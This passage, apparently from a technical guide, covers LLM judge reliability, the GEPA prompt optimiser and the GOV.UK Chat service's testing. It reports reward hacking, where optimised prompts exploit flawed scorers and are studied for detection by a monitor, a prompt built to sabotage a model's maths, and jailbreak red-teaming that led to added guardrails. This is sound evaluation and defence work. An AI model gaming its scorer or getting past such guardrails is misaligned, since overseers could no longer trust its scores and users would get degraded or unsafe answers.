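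Teams often report a judge's quality as the percentage of outputs on which it agrees with people, but this figure can be badly misleading when faults are rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge comments that other models wrote on 366 faulty programs by school students. Human experts found about 7.5 percent of the comments invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid comments but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid ones.

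Suppose a judge with roughly these error rates grades 1,000 replies from the energy supplier's answer writer, of which 75 are bad:

| | Good reply | Bad reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 888 | 57 | 945 |
| Judge rejects it | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 906 of the 1,000 replies, so it agrees with people 90.6 percent of the time. Its false alarm rate is 4 percent (37 of 925), but its missed-fault rate is 76 percent (57 of 75). A judge that passed every reply would agree with people more often, at 92.5 percent.

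Chance-corrected agreement makes the problem visible. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement they would reach by luck, given how often each of them says "good" and "bad". Here pₑ is 0.945 × 0.925 + 0.055 × 0.075 = 0.878, which makes kappa (0.906 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no better than luck.

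Such a judge is particularly bad at detecting regressions. If an edit to the prompt raises the share of bad replies from 7.5 to 20 percent, the judge's pass rate falls only from 94.5 to 92 percent. The developers could easily mistake this 2.5-point drop for noise, even though the share of good replies fell by 12.5 points.

Another judge can have almost the same raw agreement but make the opposite mistakes. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, a judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of answers. It caught 97 percent of the wrong answers but also rejected 15 percent of the right ones, often because they weren't specific enough. Its kappa works out to 0.74. This judge would be much better for a safety check, although its raw agreement is slightly lower.

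Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the labels are the same. *A Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) reports that two human markers agreed on 70 percent of a set of maths answers but had a kappa of 0. This can happen if one marker passes every answer and the other passes seven in ten. Reporting the whole table of agreements and errors is safest, because readers can calculate the other measures from it.

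### How reliable newer judges are

The 14 judges in the programming study are old, and the best current models do better on some tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.61, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o from 2024.

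On MT-Bench, where people chose the reply they preferred, progress is much harder to see. All 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, despite raw agreement of 79 to 85 percent. Much of this gap probably comes from the judges' trouble with ties, because the raw figures leave out pairs that people had called ties and the kappas apparently include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the main reason. With three equally common verdicts (first reply, second reply or tie), 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

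A judge's rank on one task is also a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Even within a task, reliability can vary by criterion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinicians' consensus on replies to users with signs of psychosis. Overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. This variation is a good reason to let users grade each criterion separately, as several EvalGen participants had asked to do.

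Most of the recent studies find that judges are too lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was to accept an answer that people had rejected. Its agreement with two human markers, measured by kappa, was 0.64 and 0.69, compared with 0.82 between the markers themselves. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse. A team therefore has to measure whether its own judge errs towards leniency or strictness.

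The judge's prompt can also create leniency. Some EvalGen participants wanted to add their graded outputs to the judge's prompt as examples. Most outputs of a decent component are good, so most of these examples would be approvals. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples skewed towards approval raised a judge's acceptance rate to 86 percent on one dataset, 29.5 points above the human rate. Balanced examples and examples skewed towards rejection both kept it within 2.5 points of the human rate.

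Features unrelated to quality can also bias a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 such biases and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several. A preference for longer replies is less of a concern now, since Norman and colleagues found almost none. However, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised the scores of poor answers by adding misleading text to them, and models built for stronger reasoning were not reliably more resistant.

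### Why teams use judges anyway

Without a judge, a team can usually read far fewer outputs. Jain and colleagues estimate that experts spent 200 hours grading about 5,000 comments from five models, or more than two minutes per comment. At that pace, one person would need a full working week to grade 1,000 replies. At the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list, a judge could read 1,000 replies of 1,500 tokens each for between 23 cents and $7.50, not counting the short verdicts it writes. A team can therefore score its whole development set after every edit and keep scoring outputs after release. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring and rapid iteration among the main reasons for using judges.

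Judges are fairly repeatable too, which helps developers compare two versions of a prompt. But a judge can repeat the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in Norman and colleagues' tests (0.992, where 1 is perfect), yet it picked the reply in one position about 69 percent of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders. Teams that use a judge to compare replies in pairs should always show it both orders.

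For the same reason, agreement between several judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marking Thai law exams had an average kappa of 0.71 with each other, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Most of the difference came from three answers on a point the marking rules didn't cover, so the models' agreement there doesn't show that they were right.

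Voting doesn't remove shared mistakes either. In the programming study, a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19 percent of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment if at least four judges objected raised this to 31 percent, but no voting rule could catch the more than a quarter of invalid comments that all 14 judges missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

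### What human grades can repair

If a team knows its judge's two error rates, it can correct the overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded. The correction is

true share of good outputs = (pass rate − m) / (1 − f − m),

where m is the missed-fault rate and f the false alarm rate. For the energy supplier's judge after the bad edit, this gives (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.04 − 0.76) = 0.80, which is the right answer. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies any error in the pass rate by five. And if the team had estimated the missed-fault rate as 70 percent when it was really 76, the result would be 85 percent.

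Jain and colleagues tested a more elaborate version, which estimates the error rates of all 14 judges together. With human grades for five models' comments, it predicted a sixth model's share of valid comments to within about 1.2 percentage points. Without any human grades, it was off by as much as 15.8 points. The five models' comments came to roughly 5,000 grades, which is more than most teams will collect for one component, though Jain and colleagues describe the set as small. With grades for only one model, the error was 2.8 points, the same as for the best voting rule.

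The correction assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the outputs change, but they may not. In *BenGER* (2026), a test on German law, GPT-5.4-mini's scores for the correctness of the result correlated with human scores at 0.76 on answers written by people, but only 0.62 on answers written by models. A revised prompt could cause a similar shift by replacing obvious faults with subtle ones, so a team should grade some new outputs by hand after any large change.

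A corrected average also doesn't show which replies are bad. The supplier would know that 20 percent of its replies were faulty, but the judge would still pass three quarters of the faulty ones. If the judge is used as a guardrail, the team needs a better judge, and human grades can help to train one. Naeem, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *AITutor-EvalKit*, trained a model with only 2 billion parameters to grade tutors' replies to mistakes in maths. It matched human labels 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5. But GPT-5 did better on perhaps the most important of the four criteria, whether the tutor's guidance was any good (70 percent against 63).

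Finding enough bad replies to grade is hard in practice. If 7.5 percent of replies are bad, a random sample of 200 contains about 15 of them, and a catch rate of 24 percent measured on 15 replies has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. The team can add bad replies from past complaints or earlier versions of the prompt, though these may be easier to spot than the bad replies that remain.

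Human grades are also less reliable when the graders disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83 percent of cases but with the majority of experts on only 51 percent. No correction formula can determine which of those figures to use. The experts first have to discuss the cases they disagree on and decide what the component should do.

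## Letting a program rewrite the prompts: GEPA

Once a team can score outputs automatically, it can leave the rewriting to a program called an optimiser. The optimiser changes a prompt, runs some test cases, keeps the new version if the score rises, and repeats this until its budget runs out. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, in which a language model reads what went wrong and revises the prompt, much as Kuhlmeier's team did by hand with the clinicians' comments.

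### Several prompts, one score

The energy supplier's system has three prompts: the router's, the answer writer's and the safety check's. Write Π for the whole set of prompts and Φ(x; Π) for the system's final output on an input x. Each test case comes with some information m for scoring it, such as the right answer or a rubric, and a metric μ turns the output and m into a score between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for

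Π* = arg max E[μ(Φ(x; Π), m)], using at most B runs,

which means the prompts with the highest expected score on the inputs the system will meet. A run sends one input through the whole system and scores the result. The models themselves don't change.

The optimiser can only estimate the expected score from a sample of inputs, so it may find prompts that suit only that sample. Also, μ scores only the final output, so a low score doesn't show which of the three prompts to change.

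Some earlier optimisers, such as TextGrad, used written feedback, but the widely used MIPROv2 uses only the score. It is part of DSPy, a programming framework in which developers declare each component's inputs and outputs, and software searches for the prompt text. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares this text to a parameter that a program can learn. One simple DSPy method runs the system, collects the cases it got right and pastes them into the prompt as worked examples. MIPROv2, from 2024, chooses instructions and examples together. In the GEPA experiments, it proposed 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples for each component. That makes 324 combinations for one component and more than 100,000 for two, so MIPROv2 uses a statistical model of the scores so far to decide which combination to try next.

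### One round of the loop

GEPA starts with the developers' own prompts and two sets of test cases. The rewriting model may read cases from the feedback set, but the optimiser uses the selection set only for scores. Each round has six steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool. A candidate is a complete set of prompts, and at first the pool contains only the developers' own.
2. Choose one component. GEPA takes them in turn.
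3. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set (three cases in the experiments) and record the trace, meaning what each component received, how it reasoned and what it produced.
4. Give a language model the component's current prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
5. Run the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score hasn't improved, discard the prompt.
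6. If it has, score the new candidate on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The written feedback in step 4 is the main advance on MIPROv2. A scoring program often has more information than the number it returns. A test of generated code produces error messages, and a test of a search system can list the documents it failed to find. For the energy supplier, the feedback might be that the reply had the wrong moving-out date and that the article on final bills was missing. A model given this feedback and the trace can work out that the router chose the wrong label, and leave the answer writer's prompt unchanged.

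A batch of three cases is a very weak test, and a useless rewrite will often pass it by luck. It is meant to save runs by rejecting obviously bad rewrites before step 6, where scoring still takes up most of the budget. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes variants that score candidates on the full selection set 20 times instead of GEPA's 30. One of the variants did best on seven of ten combinations of model and dataset, although several variants have more chances to win than one method.

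### Keeping a prompt with a lower average

The obvious choice in step 1 would be the candidate with the best average so far. GEPA uses Pareto selection instead, which also keeps candidates that do best on particular cases. Suppose the pool holds three versions of the supplier's prompts, and the selection set has four messages:

| Candidate | Billing | Outage | Moving | Two problems at once | Average |
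|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.475 |

GEPA finds the best score in each column and keeps the candidates that reach it at least once. It then removes any candidate if another is at least as good on every message and better on at least one. Here it removes B, because A beats it on every message. C stays despite its lower average, because it is the only candidate that can handle a message about two problems. GEPA then draws the next candidate at random, weighted by the number of columns each one leads, so A has a 75 percent chance and C has 25 percent.

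If GEPA always continued from A, it might use its whole budget polishing replies to simple messages. Starting from C, the rewriting model can keep whatever works for double problems and repair the rest. Agrawal and colleagues found that Pareto selection raised the average score across four tasks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always taking the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping the top four. The method's weakness is that a candidate can also lead a column through a lucky run, which will happen in some columns when there are hundreds.

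GEPA can also merge two candidates, taking the router's prompt from one and the answer writer's from the other. Merging seems to add little. In the original experiments, it raised the average by 1.1 points with one model and lowered it by 2.5 with the other. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) traced more than 2,000 candidates on five tasks and found that rewriting beat merging on every task with both models tested.

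### Before and after

One of the systems in the experiments answers questions that need several Wikipedia articles. It searches once, summarises what it finds, and then has a component write a second search query. That component's starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into a page of instructions, summarised here:

| | Starting prompt | GEPA's prompt |
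|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce a query | Find articles that the first search missed and the answer needs |
| Background | None | The first search often covers only one of the things the question is about |
| Method | None | Look in the summary for a broader or related subject and name it in the query |
| Mistakes to avoid | None | Rephrasing the question, or repeating facts already in the summary |
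| Example | None | If the summary covers a small parish but the question is about the region, search for the region's population |

This is good advice, and a person who knew the system could have written most of it. The starting prompt doesn't mention that a search has already taken place. So part of GEPA's gain on this task comes from supplying information that a careful developer would have included at the start.

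The full example names Madeira and the year 2011, so it probably comes from a particular question in the feedback set. GEPA encourages this by always instructing the rewriting model to include all niche facts about the task, because the component may not have them later.

### The original experiments

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models, the open Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. With Qwen3 8B, they also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's weights using only the scores. The table gives Qwen3 8B's results on the held-out test cases, in percent.

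| Task | Cases for feedback / selection / test | Start | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding the articles to check a claim) | 150 / 300 / 300 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| IFBench (obeying exact rules about the output) | 150 / 300 / 294 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 111 / 111 / 221 | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
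| AIME (competition maths) | 45 / 45 / 30 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | about 123 each | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, but lost to it by 6 on AIME. It beat MIPROv2 by 7 points on average. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the margin over MIPROv2 was about 6.5 points (65.2 against 58.7, from a starting score of 53.0). According to the paper's summary, the advantage over MIPROv2 is more than 10 percent, but that is true only of the best tasks.

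GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, which is 3 to 13 times fewer. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the 678 runs that GEPA needed to find its best prompt for IFBench. Neither method improved much on that task. GEPA gained 1.7 points, or five of the 294 test cases, and GRPO did slightly worse than the starting prompt. GEPA is still cheaper, and optimising GPT-4.1 Mini's prompts with it for all six tasks cost $86.

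The gains were also uneven. With GPT-4.1 Mini, HotpotQA alone accounted for more than 40 percent of the total improvement. The AIME result is fragile because the test has only 30 problems, each tried five times. Qwen3 8B's gain of 4.7 points on it amounts to seven more correct answers out of 150.

### What other teams found

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran the official GEPA software on two newer models. They started from one-line prompts and also compared the results with those of a hand-written prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and scores for overlap with the correct answer on HotpotQA.

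| Task | Model | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

GEPA clearly helped on the maths problems and did better than the human. With DeepSeek, much of the gain came from finding which form of answer the scoring program accepted, such as exact values instead of decimals. On HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing useful, and with Qwen it returned the one-line prompt unchanged. This doesn't contradict the original HotpotQA result, because Giummarra and colleagues gave the model ten paragraphs that included the relevant ones, so the prompt didn't need to explain how to search. The model could already read paragraphs and give a short answer, and the hand-written advice on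 how to do it lowered the scores.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared six optimisers on eight models, using 559 puzzles for optimisation and another 559 for testing, with three runs of each. GEPA raised the average score of six models, but the gain was statistically significant for only three of them, at about 2 points each. MIPROv2 made five models worse. Yet on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that improved most, MIPROv2 raised the score by 6.7 points and GEPA by 0.7. Every method that did well on that model could put worked examples in the prompt. No optimiser improved the average score of GPT-5.6 Luna.

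In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) found no gain from GEPA with qwen3.8-flash on a financial analysis task. On a set of very hard science questions, GEPA proposed 28 rewrites and accepted none. They conclude that optimisation can fix misunderstandings about format and procedure but can't supply knowledge the model lacks, which fits the other results.

The size of a reported gain therefore depends heavily on what the starting prompt left out. *ESPO* (2026), which introduces a rival method, starts from a deliberately weak prompt, under which Qwen3 32B got only 15 percent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. GEPA raised this to 35 percent and ESPO to 91. Most of that difference came from an output format that the scoring program didn't accept, and a developer who read a few of the failures would probably have noticed it in minutes. A team that wants to know how much an optimiser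 helps should start it from the best prompt the team has already written.

### Overfitting by machine

An optimiser can overfit a prompt much faster than a developer can by hand, most crudely when it has access to the test examples. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports an experiment in which an optimiser reached 95.3 percent when it received the test examples as feedback, but 73.4 percent when it didn't. A reader who didn't know how the team had split its data would mistake the higher figure for a great success.

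A subtler problem arises even if the optimiser sees only scores. If it tries many candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, the winner will partly be the luckiest. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that luck alone would produce as

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k),

where n is the number of selection cases, k is the number of candidates, and σ is how much the difference between a candidate and the starting prompt varies from case to case. In their HotpotQA run with DeepSeek, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9, which gives 0.0181 × 2.1, or 3.8 points. GEPA's winning prompt was only 1.3 points better than the starting prompt on the selection set, and on the test set it was 0.8 points worse. On the maths problems luck would explain 3.4 points. GEPA gained 6.0 on the selection set, and 4.4 of those points remained on the test.

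The formula is only a rough guide, because successive candidates resemble one another, but it is useful for planning. With the same σ and nine candidates, a team would need about 360 selection cases to reduce the effect of luck to 2 points. Few teams have that many for one component, so they need a held-out set that the optimiser never uses, even for scoring.

The optimiser can also write the test cases into the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) gave GEPA 200 runs to improve an AI agent on 12 hard computing tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, arranged as named lessons for individual tasks. The pass rate on those tasks rose from 62.5 to 70.8 percent. When the researchers added 10 new tasks, the pass rate on all 22 was 54.5 percent, below the original agent's 56.8 percent.

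That overall difference is a single run out of 44, but the optimised agent did better on the old tasks and worse on the new ones. It passed 17 of 24 runs on the old tasks, against 15 for the original agent, and 7 of 20 on the new ones, against 10. These numbers are small, and the researchers' company makes the optimiser that won the comparison. The named lessons in the prompt are still direct evidence of overfitting, whatever the scores. After a second round on all 22 tasks, the prompt had 195 lines.

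A held-out set drawn from the same source may not reveal this problem. *TextReg* (2026) describes optimised prompts that still do well on new cases of the same kind but get worse on harder or slightly different ones. If GEPA tuned the energy supplier's prompt on winter messages, the prompt might pass a held-out set of winter messages but do badly in summer, when more people move house. A team could guard against this by holding back a whole month of messages or every message of one type.

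Overfitting is not inevitable. In the GEPA experiments, scores fell less from the selection set to the test set with GEPA's instructions than with prompts containing worked examples. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a different genetic search to find prompts that work in five languages. Scores on unseen data improved substantially before some overfitting appeared in the later steps, so stopping early is an easy precaution.

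### Prompts that please the scorer

An optimiser raises whatever score it receives, so it also exploits the flaws that automatic scoring usually has. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser whose judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so every answer began with a standard preamble full of those words. The scores went up, but the answers contained nothing new. The project's developers also overfitted the judge's prompt, tuning it until the judge matched human labels on 80 percent of a small sample. On the full collection, it matched only 52 percent.

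What counts as cheating is not always clear. When Yang and Li ran GEPA with gpt-6 on the financial task, the optimised prompt included templates from the scoring rubric and a warning that violations score zero. GEPA had derived these from the feedback on failed cases. Yang and Li attribute 3.5 points of the gain to copying the rubric and 10.5 to better instructions. That division is doubtful, since the two figures add up to 14 points while the reported scores rose by almost 19, and the test had only 20 cases. If the rubric describes what users want, it belongs in the prompt, and leaving it out of the starting prompt was an oversight. Copying it does harm only where it differs from what users want.

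Even an accurate score may cover too little of the task. In the chess study, prompts that helped models solve more puzzles didn't lead to significantly better moves, on average, when the models played against a chess engine.

### Moving the prompt to another model

Agrawal and colleagues also tested the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, unchanged, on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised its average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from running GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Half of the 9.0 points came from HotpotQA, where the prompt explains a search procedure that any model would need.

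Later results on reusing prompts across models are mixed. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) reports that prompts from Qwen3 8B helped models from two other families in most cases. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had optimised with DeepSeek did not reliably help other models, and hand-written prompts did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores in that study are consistent with only 36 questions per test, in which case one answer is worth almost 3 points. Lesort and colleagues tested 49 transfers between models, using prompts from several optimisers. Scores rose in 31 cases and fell in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

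An optimised prompt usually contains some text that explains the task and some that compensates for a particular model's habits. The explanations should transfer better to another model. An instruction can also have side effects on one model but not another. A team that changes models should therefore rerun the optimiser, or at least compare the old optimised prompt with the unoptimised one on the new model.

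### Reading the result

People can read and edit an optimised prompt, unlike a change to a model's weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how much this helps by giving GEPA three tasks with flawed scoring. In one, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The grader also read the criticism, so the model scored better if it insisted that every link was fine.

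When GEPA found prompts that often exploited such flaws, the prompts usually described the trick in plain words. A monitoring model detected the exploit more reliably by reading these prompts than by reading the written reasoning of models that had learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the passages describing the trick. Cheating fell, and the answers improved by the standard the researchers actually cared about.

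The conditions were favourable. In most runs the researchers told the optimiser to look for exploits, because the rewriting models otherwise seemed to avoid suggesting them, though a check without that instruction supported the same conclusion. The model that deleted the passages also had information identifying the trick to remove, which a reviewer normally wouldn't have. A prompt reveals only the behaviour it adds. In an early version of the word task, the model hardly ever criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to mention this behaviour.

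Readable text can also have effects that no reader would predict. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) raises this problem about prompts in general. Agrawal and colleagues found an example by running GEPA in reverse, searching for a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail at maths without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt was an ordinary instruction mixed with a few facts, such as that honey never spoils, which a reviewer would have found odd but harmless. Accuracy fell from 76 percent to 10 percent, mostly because the model began to copy the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

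Length makes review even harder, because nobody can easily judge which of 195 lines matter. Biddulph and Carroll addressed this by automating ablation. A model repeatedly proposes passages to cut, and the program keeps the shorter versions that score well. Many prompts became much shorter without lowering the score. A team should still check the cuts by hand, because an instruction for a rare emergency, such as a customer who smells gas, may have no effect on the average score and would be among the first cut.

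## Testing a public service with outside red teams: GOV.UK Chat

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far, usually on one component at a time. GOV.UK Chat is a whole service that answers questions about government guidance in the UK government's smartphone app. It uses several components, which all had to work before the public could rely on them. Its developers at the Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, have written about the project since the first prototype in 2023.

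*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls the team's approach evaluation-driven development. The team defines what counts as success, measures every change against it and abandons what doesn't work. Red teams from elsewhere in government also attacked the system at several points, and at least one of these attacks led to a change in its design.

### From a question to an answer

The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I've just had a baby, do you know what help I can get?" It says a good answer combines guidance from the tax authority and two other departments. The chatbot produces this answer by retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question.

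The table shows how a question moves through the system. It is based on the team's account, its developer documentation (*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*) and an October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Personal data check | Ordinary code looks for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one |
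| Jailbreak check | A language model returns "pass" or "fail", depending on whether the user seems to be trying to trick the system into inappropriate output |
| Router | A model decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for advice, a question for GOV.UK or something else, and picks a way to respond |
| Retrieval | A search by meaning looks through about 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages |
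| Answer writer | A model writes an answer from the passages it receives, with links to the pages |
| Output check | Another model call tests the answer against numbered rules, and the system withholds it if it breaks one |

The answer writer depends heavily on the search. The 2023 prototype handled whole pages and couldn't answer some questions because the relevant page was too long for the model. The team later split pages at their headings and weighted documents by type so that current guidance would rank higher.

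The team also changed the router. In the first public pilot, some users got no answer because their questions were too ambiguous, so the team let the chatbot ask a clarifying question. The same change would help the energy supplier's customer whose message fitted two labels, since the router there had to guess.

### What changed in the prompt

The team describes several changes to the answer writer's system prompt. The prompt now uses chain of thought, where the model reasons step by step, and "goal-oriented prompting", which presumably tells the model what an answer should achieve. It also gives clear instructions to use only GOV.UK guidance and to write in GOV.UK's style. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the model gives a partial answer and points the user to the nearest page.

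The passages and the answer are now in JSON, a format with labelled fields that ordinary code can read. Each passage comes with a description of its page and the headings above it. Without these, a model might receive a sentence about an income limit with nothing to show which benefit it applies to.

According to the Government Digital Service, this work significantly improved accuracy and completeness, and helped to prevent invented links. The claim about links is easy to believe, because code can compare a link in a labelled field with the list of retrieved pages. But the team published no scores from before and after any single change, so outsiders can't tell which changes mattered. It would be most useful to test the prompt without its request for step-by-step reasoning, because Verhees and colleagues found that such requests often helped an older model but did little for one trained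 to reason.

Outsiders can't run that ablation because the team moved the prompts into a private package when it made the rest of the code public in January 2025. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) gives two reasons. Jailbreak testing had shown that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, and the prompts contain examples of bad behaviour in inflammatory language that could embarrass the government. The developers accepted that this would make the prompts harder to edit and test. Keeping the prompts private was probably the right decision for a public service, but it leaves them out of the best-documented case of government prompt development.

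### Six criteria

After the early tests, the team settled on six criteria:

- groundedness: the answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content
- relevance and answer rate: it addresses the question, and the system handles out-of-scope questions correctly
- factual accuracy: GOV.UK sources support every fact
- factual completeness: the answer includes all necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
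- reputational safety: the system limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output

Some of these criteria overlap, but an answer can meet one and fail another. If the search returns the Scottish childcare rules to a parent in England, a faithful summary of them is grounded but wrong. The criteria also conflict. A chatbot that refuses every difficult question will be very accurate, so the list has to include the answer rate.

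Each change was supposed to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. That is stricter than requiring a higher average, which can rise while one criterion gets worse. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because scores also vary by chance. If a change has no real effect and each of the six scores is independently as likely to rise as to fall, the probability that none falls is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. The team must therefore allow for some noise, but it hasn't published how large a drop it tolerates.

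### Three kinds of evaluation

Most of the routine evaluation is automated. The team's public testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, has a separate task for each component and compares the expected output with the actual one. The router's test data are questions with the correct label. The answer writer's test data are questions with an ideal answer, and an LLM judge estimates factual precision (roughly, how much of the answer is right) and factual recall (how much of the ideal answer it contains). Testing the components separately shows whether a bad answer came from the wrong label, the wrong passages or the writing.

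The tool can use Amazon's Nova models as judges, so the judge doesn't have to come from the same company as the model that writes the answers. Using a different company's model is a sensible precaution, although models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes when judging. The team hasn't published its test sets or how often its judge's ratings match people's.

In manual evaluation, content designers and subject experts from several departments read conversations and score the answers. The team counts red-teaming as part of manual evaluation. The third kind, automated live monitoring, flags possible safety and quality problems in real conversations for a person to review.

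The team also rules out fixes aimed at particular queries, because the chatbot has to cover hundreds of thousands of pages. Avoiding such fixes is a good defence against manual overfitting.

### Attacks from across government

The adversarial testing began before any member of the public saw the chatbot. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases, most of them a couple of weeks long. In the first three, which were internal, colleagues from across government tried to break the system or make it misbehave. Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, wrote in reply to a reader that the model had been quite robust, but that testers had found some exploits and the team had added safeguards. After the internal phases, the team let in a dozen users and then invited 1,000 more.

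A later round had a larger effect. In *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record from July, the developers wrote that red-team testing had exposed several problems that they "didn't believe we could resolve with prompt engineering". So they added a check on the finished answer.

The developers considered three designs for checking answers against a set of rules. Separate model calls for each rule would have been easier to understand, but slower and more expensive. A fine-tuned model might have been more accurate, but it needed a large training set. They chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o with all the rules in one prompt, which had done well in tests and could be ready for the pilot. The current version returns the numbers of any rules the answer broke, so developers can at least see why the system blocked it. The rules cover matters such as personal information, advice on illegal acts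 and political rhetoric.

The model that writes the answer reads its instructions and the attacker's message together, so a clever message can interfere with the instructions. An output check helps because it judges the answer under a different prompt, and the attacker has to defeat both layers. But both layers are language models, so they are not fully independent. If each missed 10 percent of attacks, 1 percent would get past both if the misses were independent, but 10 percent would if both missed the same attacks.

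The developers considered missed faults acceptable in a closed pilot and worried more about false alarms. That made sense for a small group of invited users, but a public release needs low rates of both errors, and the team has not published either rate.

By the first public pilot in November 2024, the testers included the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking, the Government Digital Service acknowledged that internal tests had produced jailbreaks. It had strengthened the guardrails in response but warned that jailbreaks were still possible.

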